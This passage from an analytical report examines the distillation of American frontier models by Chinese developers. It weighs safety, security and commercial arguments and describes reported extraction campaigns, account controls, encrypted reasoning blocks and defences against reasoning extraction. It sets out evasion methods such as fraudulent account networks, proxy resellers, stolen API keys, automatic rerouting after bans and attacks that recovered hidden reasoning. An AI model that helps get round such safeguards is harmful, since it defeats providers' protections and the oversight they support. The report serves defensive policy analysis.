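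Weak safeguards in a Kimi model could have causes other than distillation. Moonshot may have spent little on safety training, or it may see little point in refusals when it publishes the weights and anyone can train the refusals away. ByteDance says it avoids distillation, so if its models refused as rarely as Moonshot's, common practice among Chinese developers would be a likelier explanation than copying.

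If Moonshot had never copied anything, it would presumably still have released a model with weak safeguards, but a less capable one. Copying adds harm mostly by making the model more capable. The argument that copying is dangerous because safeguards are lost therefore depends on how much capability distillation added, which outsiders can't measure well.

### Dangerous skill from harmless answers

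According to the dual-use argument, refusing dangerous requests does not keep dangerous ability out of the copies, because harmful and harmless tasks draw on the same skills, and a student model trained on harmless examples improves at those skills in general. This argument underlies OpenAI's example of benign coding answers.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that scientific reasoning, a common target of copying, could matter for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that agentic coding, another common target, could raise the risk of cyberattacks. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training an older open model on a safeguarded model's ostensibly harmless answers closed about 40% of its gap with an unrestricted frontier model in a hazardous field.

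Kimi K3's results could count against the argument. Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. If K3 did learn from Fable, its hacking skills lagged well behind those of the leading American models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (another Chinese open-weight model) | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
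| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | 17 steps | 11 steps | 28.5 steps |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests an explanation. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for help with advanced cyberattacks, so a dataset collected from Claude would contain plenty of ordinary programming but little expert hacking. If this is right, blocking harmful outputs keeps some dangerous skills out of copied models.

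This is a conjecture, and ordinary delay might explain the gap just as well. The Decoder reports an earlier British estimate that open models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. The conjecture would be easier to judge if we knew whether K3 lags further in hacking than in ordinary coding, and whether a model trained without Claude's outputs has the same weakness. For now, it seems likely that a model trained on harmless answers picks up some dangerous skill, and that blocking the worst requests keeps it from picking up some of the rest.

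### Military use and export controls

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents the national-security argument at length. China's military and security agencies use models from Chinese companies, and better models would make those agencies more dangerous. Distillation improves the models sooner than American chip export controls would otherwise allow. CNAS concludes that distillation threatens American security, even when the provider doesn't know who its customer is.

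The first premise is well supported. CNAS reports that Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that uses DeepSeek. Anthropic describes a more direct connection between copying and state control of information. It says DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid such topics.

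Neither example shows that copied capabilities made the difference. The army unit could presumably have used a model that owed nothing to Claude or GPT, so the argument again depends on how much distillation contributes. CNAS admits that nobody can measure this cleanly, and benchmark results don't settle the question. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding benchmarks than on abstract puzzles. CNAS observes that distillation would produce this pattern, but so would focusing limited resources on skills that earn money.

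CNAS also argues that skilled firms in a fierce market would be unlikely to run such campaigns if they gained nothing from them. But the campaigns that Anthropic reported would have cost only around $10 million, even on the higher of the earlier estimates. That spending shows that the data was worth about that much to the companies, so it may have made only a modest contribution.

American agencies express more confidence. According to CyberScoop, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI wrote in a joint advisory in September that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategies. Kratsios was more guarded about the quality of the copies in his April memo. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, he wrote that they do not fully replicate the originals, though they can perform comparably on select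 benchmarks at lower cost.

Anthropic argues that distillation undermines export controls and also strengthens the case for them. These claims are compatible, because a copier still needs chips. IAPS likewise wants American policy on distillation to address access to advanced chips. But supporters of this argument can explain almost any result, crediting distillation when a Chinese model does well and export controls when it does badly. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to the controls. If so, those chips might explain some of K3's performance.

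Restrictions also face a strategic objection from the technology writer Kevin Xu, which Nathan Lambert repeats in Interconnects. A company that relies on distillation may never learn the techniques it would need to take the lead, so cutting it off could give the United States a short-term advantage but produce a stronger competitor later. This is speculative, but anyone who defends restrictions on national-security grounds should say how long they expect the advantage to last.

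### The commercial motive

A frontier model costs a great deal to develop, and its provider recovers that money by selling something competitors can't match. If a competitor can copy the model's useful capabilities and sell them cheaply or release them for free, the provider has to cut its prices or lose customers. It therefore has a reason to prevent copying even if the copy poses no safety risk. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that Chinese open-weight releases threaten the business model of companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars.

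The companies are open about their commercial interest in preventing copying. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes two complaints that are not about safety: Google's description of such copying as a form of intellectual property theft, and OpenAI's complaint to Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work.

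Because providers have a financial motive to restrict copying, they would probably impose similar restrictions even if the safety arguments were wrong. The restrictions are therefore poor evidence of danger, although the motive doesn't make the safety arguments wrong. Cases where safety and profit favor different policies are more informative. A provider concerned only with safety might license its outputs to a competitor that promised strong safeguards and independent testing. A rule against building any competing model, however safe, makes more sense as protection for the business. Lambert says that providers generally include such a rule in their terms but have largely not enforced it.

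### The charge of double standards

Critics find it hard to sympathise with companies that trained on other people's work without asking. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books to train Claude. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts this at about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works, and describes a sceptical reaction when Anthropic complained of copying five months later. Computer Weekly reports that music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion and that OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York.

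Anthropic told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training on copyrighted works is fair use because it analyses statistical relationships in the text and does not prevent the sale of the originals. A Chinese developer could make a similar argument about training on Claude's answers, and could add that somebody paid for them. The point about sales is weaker in that case, because a model trained on Claude's answers may compete directly with Claude, though many authors would reply that AI-written text competes with their work too.

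In their published complaints, the providers point to a difference in conduct, since the copiers opened fraudulent accounts and broke terms they had accepted. That is a fair answer to the claim that training on any available text is always acceptable. It is a weaker answer for Anthropic, whose settlement was also about how it obtained its data. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' approach differed from their own, and none had replied by publication.

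China's government makes a similar charge. In July, its Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It complained that Washington ignored how soon Chinese models appeared after American ones, and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry added in September that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide. It accused the United States of trying to keep a monopoly in computing power and data, and threatened countermeasures.

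The point about timing is weak because copying can be fast. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The ministry's point about American companies is stronger. Lambert writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

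Providers can answer that permission makes the difference, since the Forum counts distillation as authorised when an open model's licence permits it. Neither of the ministry's statements addresses the fraudulent accounts, which ordinary distillation doesn't require. But the providers' answer doesn't cover xAI, whose founder admitted to partly distilling OpenAI's closed models. CNAS avoids the problem by defining adversarial distillation as copying for the benefit of a foreign adversary. That definition may suit a paper on national security, but it treats the same act differently depending on the copier's nationality.

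### The cost to open research and competition

Lambert accepts more of the providers' case than these critics do. In *The distillation panic*, he writes that nobody should be able to get information from a model that its developer didn't intend to reveal, and he wants American companies to be able to protect their APIs. But he objects to the term "distillation attack", because the wrongdoing is the hacking, jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) or faking of an identity. He would call such conduct jailbreaking or abuse, and he fears that the current term will make distillation, a standard research method, look criminal.

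Lambert expects vague rules and paperwork rather than an outright congressional ban on open models. He expects the rules to make Chinese open-weight models too risky for American users, with academics and small companies losing the most. He estimates that building American replacements and getting people to adopt them would take more than six months, and that by then many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects. The Chinese companies would probably keep copying. His concern evidently extends beyond academia, as China's Ministry of Commerce says nearly 200 American startups have urged their government to preserve access to Chinese open models.

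The providers and their supporters agree with part of this. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", the Forum says it doesn't want to discourage authorised uses, and CNAS proposes narrow sanctions that would spare legitimate research. These assurances help little in practice, because providers have to infer a customer's purpose from its requests. The Forum acknowledges that every extraction method it describes may have benign uses, so even a well-meant restriction will affect some benign users.

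### What each argument would justify

If it is true that copied models lose the original's safeguards, that supports limits on collecting outputs to train models that other people will use without safeguards. It gives little reason to stop a university from training a small model it never releases, or to stop a competitor that matches the original's safeguards and lets outsiders test them. Licences with safety conditions would fit this concern better than a ban on all competing models.

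The dual-use argument supports broader measures because the individual requests look harmless. A provider would have to watch for bulk collection of ordinary coding and science answers, or withhold especially instructive outputs, such as reasoning traces, from every customer. Both measures affect innocent customers, so the case for them depends on how much dangerous skill a copied model can learn from harmless answers.

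The national security argument concerns who receives the capability, so it supports identity checks, regional bans, action against resellers and controls on chips. It is no direct reason to hide a reasoning trace from an American hospital, but a provider that can't tell the hospital from a reseller may hide it anyway.

Commercial interest could lead a company to adopt any restriction its customers will tolerate, including a ban on building competitors. That interest is a good enough reason for a company to enforce its own contracts, but governments would need a further reason to help, since cheaper competing models also benefit the public.

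## Reported extraction campaigns and the controls on accounts

Between February and September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published reports of attempts to copy their models. Each company investigated its own traffic, so nearly all the figures come from the companies making the accusations.

Google and OpenAI reported first, both on 12 February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google didn't name who was responsible. It attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, and said it had seen no direct attacks on its AI models by government-backed hacking groups. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) points out that this was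 Google's own assessment, which presented the company as both victim and hero.

OpenAI sent its memo to the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect its models' outputs automatically. OpenAI also said that accounts associated with the employees had tried to hide the source of their requests by using third-party routers, services that pass requests on to several providers' models. OpenAI suggested in the memo that its efforts to block distillation had not ended it.

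Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them, totaling about 190 million exchanges. OpenAI published its report on the July campaign on 30 September.

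| Reported by | Accused | Period | Volume | Accounts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Nobody named | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given | Reasoning in languages other than English |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 exchanges | Not given | Reasoning, grading |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Hundreds | Agentic work, coding, computer vision |
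| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million exchanges | Not given | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million exchanges | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million exchanges | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million exchanges | Not given | Reasoning |
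| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million exchanges | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning, grading, training tasks |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 exchanges | Over 1,500 | Coding sessions, grading |
| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 requests | Over 4,000 | Hidden reasoning |

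The totals cover periods of different lengths. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July averaged about 860,000 a day. If Alibaba's campaign ran for the full three months, it averaged about 1.6 million a day, so DeepSeek's daily rate was roughly half of Alibaba's, although its total was only a twelfth as large.

Some of these exchanges may never have become training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges. A company short of computing power might forward requests partly to keep its service running. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its training systems.

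Even so, Alibaba's total is evidence about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, and the upper end matches the "several trillion" in Zhu's example. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be only 0.3 trillion. The September figures therefore make it more plausible that distillation matters a great deal, at least for Alibaba, but that depends heavily on how long the exchanges were.

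### Why providers look for patterns

A request for detailed working can come from a copier or an honest customer, so a provider learns much more by comparing accounts.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Say that one account in 10,000 belongs to an extraction campaign, and that half of the campaign accounts ask for full working, compared with 1% of ordinary accounts. The odds that an account asking for full working belongs to a campaign are then

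(1 / 9,999) × (0.5 / 0.01) ≈ 1 / 200.

A provider that banned every such account would ban about 200 innocent customers for each campaign account. Suppose the account also shares a payment card with dozens of others that send nearly identical prompts, and that 40% of campaign accounts do this but only one ordinary account in 10,000 does. This multiplies the odds that the account belongs to a campaign by 0.4 / 0.0001, or 4,000, raising them from about 1 to 200 to about 20 to 1.

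The multiplication assumes that the two signals are unrelated among ordinary customers, which won't always be true. A consultancy that compares AI models might give 50 engineers the same company card and the same test questions. The provider would then be overconfident and might close legitimate accounts.

Anthropic reported signals of this kind in February. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, which suggested that one workload was being spread across many accounts. Volume by itself is a weaker signal. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large business customers can produce some of the same signals as copiers.

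A campaign can also look small when each account is viewed separately. In OpenAI's case, the 16,000 requests came from more than 4,000 users, an average of about four each over two days. According to The Tribune, OpenAI found the wider cluster of more than 15,000 users by looking for related patterns in their prompts. The accounts that relayed Moonshot's customers to Claude averaged fewer than six requests a day, which is less than many people send to a chatbot. Alibaba was easier to notice because, at its peak, it sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 per account.

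### How the companies identified the copiers

After linking a group of accounts, a provider still has to find out who controls them. In February, Anthropic said it had identified each company with "high confidence" from network addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. Other companies that had seen the same activity confirmed some of the findings. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans.

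Attribution is harder when several companies use the same account. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In such cases, the provider has to work out who sent each request.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic's September report lists web domains and a network address for a network of fake dating apps, so other investigators can look them up, but it gives no such list for the distillation campaigns. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for blaming people linked to Moonshot and declined to give more information "for security reasons". This may be a good reason, since a copier who learns which clues exposed it can avoid leaving them next time, but it means readers have to trust a company that competes with the accused.

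OpenAI also left out details it could have given without revealing its methods. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI did not say how many of the users were linked to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded. OpenAI described the requests as "not necessarily successful" and was unsure whether one actor was behind them all.

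The campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July, after Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so the requests made at the peak can't have contributed to the released model. The activity began on 1 July, about two weeks before the release, but at low volume. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* says that OpenAI's allegations, if true, raise the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to train K3. Moonshot denied in July that it had made K3 by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot could have collected data earlier without detection, but the July campaign doesn't disprove its denial.

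Anthropic's report also gives little support to Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude Fable. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Kratsios said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Fable without detection. Anthropic says the campaigns it found targeted its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was Zhipu's. Kratsios may have had other evidence.

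Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. If these are hidden patterns that a model picks up when it is trained on another model's outputs, they would be better evidence than account records. Outside researchers could repeat the test on models with published weights if the Treasury explained what to look for.

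The American agencies' joint advisory in September also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. All but StepFun appear in Anthropic's reports. This overlap is only modest corroboration, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may have relied on them. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists the American models each company targeted, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok in DeepSeek's case. It says the campaigns "likely" took place with the Chinese government's awareness, a weaker claim than that the government directed them. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

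### Controls on who may have an account

American providers differ on which Chinese customers they accept. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* reports that Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under rules that ban distillation. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it says it can enforce its protections. Google and OpenAI have both reportedly supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as American export law allows.

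The Atlantic Council regards the subsidiaries as a loophole. But OpenAI's approach has an advantage, because a customer that signs up under its own name is easier to watch. OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba this summer when it suspected distillation. Anthropic, which had already barred Alibaba, had to find it behind thousands of false identities. However, a subsidiary with a legitimate account can collect outputs cheaply until the provider becomes suspicious.

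Identity checks are meant to catch customers who hide where they are or whom they work for. Anthropic can ask a user for proof of identity after it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't comply. It has also tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which it says copiers exploited most often. These accounts exist partly to make access easier for people with little money or an unusual purpose, so some of those people face the extra checks.

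Rate limits cap how much an account can send in a given time. They make large campaigns more expensive, but a copier can respond by opening more accounts. If Anthropic had allowed each account only 50 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed about 60,000 accounts to keep up its peak rate, instead of the roughly 3,500 it used. Such a low limit would also make Claude useless for many ordinary software products. A higher limit would disrupt customers less, but it wouldn't have affected Moonshot's relay accounts.

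Bans work best when the provider removes a whole network at once, so Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation before banning them. A premature ban can warn the copier and leave most of its accounts active, but waiting lets the extraction continue. At Alibaba's peak rate, each extra day of investigation would have given it nearly 3 million more exchanges.

Providers can investigate faster if they share what they find. Zhipu, for example, collected answers to cybersecurity problems from another American company's model and had Claude grade them. Anthropic could see the grading and the other company could see the answers, but each needed the other's records to follow the whole process. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. OpenAI reported its July findings to the Frontier Model Forum and through government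 channels, and worked with outside services to disrupt accounts that used those services to reach its models.

In her Senate testimony, Toner argued for working on measures like these, which also help against other threats, instead of measures that only hinder distillation. Anthropic's September report supports her argument. The operators of the fake dating apps reached Claude through the same kind of Chinese resale networks that copiers use, and so did someone who used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. A provider that gets better at finding these networks can therefore catch several kinds of misuse.

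### Resellers, replacement accounts and bought conversations

Proxy services, also known as transfer stations, sell access to American models in China. They open accounts in permitted countries and charge customers elsewhere to use them. Anthropic says they rely on false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider). Stolen keys are especially hard for identity checks to catch because the account belongs to a real customer. If a proxy uses a key stolen from a hospital, for example, the hospital will have passed any check the provider made.

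The proxies also hide copiers among other customers. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. The account behind the virus grant application served more than a dozen unconnected customers. Many of these services' customers probably just want help with their work in a country where Claude isn't available, and their requests make the accounts look ordinary.

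Replacement accounts limit what a ban can achieve. Alibaba's first pool contained nearly 5,000 accounts, and when Anthropic banned it, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool. According to the agencies' advisory, some operators used software that automatically switched to another route whenever a provider blocked one. A ban may still cost the copier money and delay its work, but the provider has to detect the new accounts from the beginning.

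Copiers can also avoid sending requests. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. These users may have had valid accounts and asked ordinary questions, so their requests would show no sign of extraction, and SenseTime would not need an account. Tom's Hardware considers this trade the main reason providers can't stop distillation entirely. Fedasiuk similarly says that any customer who lawfully receives a model's outputs can turn them into training data.

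According to Anthropic, MiniMax runs its own resale service through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations. The inference is plausible, although a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because customers in China can get them elsewhere.

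A copier who buys conversations can't choose the tasks, has to sort through whatever the users happened to ask, and also receives other people's private information. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people in the conversations that Chinese developers fed to Claude. A provider could act against the apps and resellers that sell logs, but it can't tell directly from a customer's request that someone will later sell the answer. But it can reduce the value of each transcript by hiding the model's reasoning from everyone.

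### Whether better controls would be enough

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives that make distillation attractive, even if they make copying much more expensive or the resulting models much worse. It suggests that governments might need broader policy tools.

The estimated cost of copying gives some support to this view. On the higher of the earlier estimates, 16 million exchanges would cost up to $10 million. A company as large as Alibaba could still afford the data if account controls tripled that cost. A shortage of chips may also lead a Chinese developer to keep copying after a steep price rise. CNAS says that American export controls have left China with a large and growing deficit in computing power.

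Anthropic's counts grew from 16 million exchanges in February to about 190 million in September, which also suggests that bans have not discouraged copiers. Some of the growth may come from better detection, and the later report covers more companies. But the counts also rose for the two companies counted in both reports, despite Anthropic's public accusation and new defences. Moonshot went from 3.4 million exchanges to 23 million, and DeepSeek from 150,000 to 12.1 million.

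Zhipu's behaviour is more ambiguous evidence. It tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its employees thought had weaker safeguards. This fits RAND's argument, since Zhipu still wanted the data and found another source. But it also shows that a provider can make one model a poor target for one kind of skill. Zhipu might not have found another source if every comparable model had been equally well protected.

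Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Selling a model only to selected customers may be the most effective account control, but it gives up most of the revenue and denies the model to nearly everyone with a legitimate use for it, so few providers would want to restrict all their models this way.

Fedasiuk proposes sanctions on Chinese developers that commit fraud on an industrial scale, while leaving distillation itself legal. Sanctions could change the incentives more than further account bans, because a sanctioned company might lose foreign customers and suppliers as well as its Claude accounts. They would also require better public evidence. A provider can reasonably close an account on strong suspicion, but a government that punishes a whole company should be able to explain how it knows the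 company was responsible.

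## What providers withhold from every API caller

Account controls work only if the provider can tell who a customer is. A provider can partly avoid that problem by giving every customer less to copy. It mainly withholds the reasoning trace.

OpenAI has hidden its reasoning models' traces since it released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Users saw only a summary written by a second model, which Landymore called "heavily watered-down" in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*. PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* quotes OpenAI's reasons, which included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. OpenAI wanted to monitor an unfiltered trace, but if customers could read it too, the company would have had to remove anything that broke its safety policies. Providers might therefore keep hiding traces even if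 nobody tried to copy their models.

Google and Anthropic do much the same. Allouah and colleagues cite all three companies' documentation as examples of providers hiding the full trace or replacing it with a summary.

### Why an application returns reasoning it can't read

Hiding the trace creates a practical problem for applications that call a model several times during one task. The model doesn't remember earlier requests, so the developer's program usually sends the whole conversation again each time. If the program can't see the model's reasoning, it needs some other way to send it back. Take the insurance developer from the beginning, whose tool now looks up records before it decides a claim:

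1. The program sends the model its standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of tools it may use, and a claim for water damage.
2. The model works out that the damage happened two days before the policy began, but that the customer may have renewed an older policy. It decides to ask for the customer's policy history.
3. The API returns the request for the history in readable form and the reasoning as an encrypted block.
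4. The program looks up the history, adds it to the conversation and sends everything back, including the block.
5. The provider's servers decrypt the block, so the model can see why it wanted the history. It finds an earlier policy and approves the claim.

Without the block, the context at the last step would show only that the model had requested the history. The model would have to find the problem with the dates again, which takes more tokens, and might miss it the second time.

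The developer can read the instructions, the tool calls, their results, the final answer and any summary. The developer can store, return or delete the encrypted block, but can't read it.

Tom's Hardware explains that the provider doesn't have to store the reasoning if the customer's software holds it. This may appeal to customers with privacy concerns, such as an insurer that doesn't want its customers' claims stored on another company's servers. But it also gives customers huge numbers of encrypted traces, and some of those customers are trying to copy the model. In mid-2026, outside researchers and providers found that hidden reasoning could be recovered through the leading companies' APIs, and the companies then blocked the reported methods.

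### Tying reasoning to its conversation

OpenAI and Anthropic now limit where a program can use an encrypted block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says altering earlier turns of a conversation is a common technique in illicit distillation. Anthropic's API therefore checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* describes a similar rule for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

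| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| If earlier messages change | The API discards the reasoning that came after them | The API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to drop the affected blocks |
| Use by another model | Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the block | Anthropic restricts transfers from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards |
| Use by another account | The API limits reuse between organisations | On four recent models, only the account that created the block, or one linked to it, can use it |

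Anthropic's rule about earlier messages covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. This spares established customers some work, but leaves their accounts without the protection on those four models.

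The rule interferes with some ordinary programming. A long task can exceed the amount of text a model can handle, so many applications replace older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. Others insert reminders into earlier turns or change the list of tools halfway through. All of these edits can now cause an error. Anthropic offers its own compaction service and a way to change tools without editing earlier turns, but both are still in beta. Developers with good compaction code of their own may have to replace it with Anthropic's.

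They can also tell the API to drop the affected blocks, and it then reports which ones it dropped. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because it can significantly increase output tokens. Honest customers benefit mainly because an unedited conversation lets the API reuse more of its cached work, which makes responses faster and cheaper.

The limits on moving blocks between accounts and models affect fewer people. Anthropic wants to stop copiers from carrying harvested transcripts to new accounts after a ban, and to keep a leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning inside it. It automatically links accounts within the same parent organisation, so most companies shouldn't notice the limits. A consultancy that builds a tool in its own account and hands a half-finished task to its client's account would lose the reasoning. An application that plans with an expensive model and passes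 the rest of the work to a cheaper one might lose it too.

### Limits on token probabilities

Providers also restrict access to the model's probabilities for possible next tokens. OpenAI and Google tightened their limits in 2024 because of the attack by Carlini and colleagues.

A provider that hides a model's reasoning must also hide the token probabilities for that reasoning. If an API listed the most likely tokens at each position of the hidden trace, the list would nearly always include the token the model had chosen, and a caller could piece together most of the trace.

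Probabilities for the final answer are useful to honest developers. Suppose the insurance tool answers "approve" or "reject". If the model gives "approve" a probability of 98%, the developer might let the decision stand, but at 51% a person should probably look at the claim. Without the probability, the developer could send the same claim 20 times and count the answers, but that costs 20 times as much and gives only a rough estimate. Withholding probabilities hurts someone trying to copy a skill less, because ordinary fine-tuning needs only text.

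### How well hidden reasoning is protected

OpenAI tested its protections by having automated attackers try to recover reasoning that a model had generated for an earlier prompt. The attackers adapted their approach as they went. They had no inside access, according to IT之家, and the results combine six attacker models. Asianet Newsable also gives the results for attempts to extract reasoning from the current request:

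| Reasoning the attacker wanted | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Earlier reasoning used to be easier to extract than current reasoning, but it is now harder. That would make sense if the new API rules explained much of the change, since the API can leave out old reasoning, while a model needs its current reasoning to answer. But at the same time, OpenAI also trained the new models to refuse extraction requests and added classifiers that check inputs and outputs. OKdiario reports that OpenAI is applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, so repeating the test on that model could show how much they help without a change of model.

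A low success rate can still produce some successes over many attempts. The July campaign involved 16,000 requests. If each request were one attempt, that many would produce about 8,640 successes at the old rate for earlier reasoning, 32 at the new rate for earlier reasoning, and 144 at the new rate for current reasoning. Real copiers may think of approaches that the automated attackers missed, though OpenAI would presumably close many of their accounts long before they sent that many requests.

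Anthropic's figure, by contrast, estimates how much copiers obtained in practice, so it reflects all of the company's measures together. On 12 October, Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists controls on the movement of reasoning, classifiers, and bans and usage caps for persistent abusers.

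The estimate also depends on what the copiers did. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the drop doesn't prove that attackers have given up or aren't using other providers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so the count would fall whether a copier stopped or switched to a method Anthropic couldn't detect.

Whether the true reduction is closer to tenfold or a hundredfold matters a good deal. If copiers had been extracting a trillion reasoning tokens, a hundredfold reduction would leave them with 10 billion. A tenfold reduction would leave them with 100 billion, which is five times the size of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning dataset that Lambert mentions. A reduction at the lower end of Anthropic's claim could therefore still leave copiers with plenty of training data.

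No outside party has verified either company's figure. OpenAI's comes from an internal evaluation, and KultureGeek notes that Anthropic's comes from its own measurements. The researchers who reported the weaknesses this summer could confirm only that their own attacks no longer worked. Outsiders could repeat OpenAI's test fairly easily if the company gave them accounts and promised not to ban them. Anthropic's would be harder to repeat because an auditor would need to see customers' traffic.

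### Altering outputs so that they teach less

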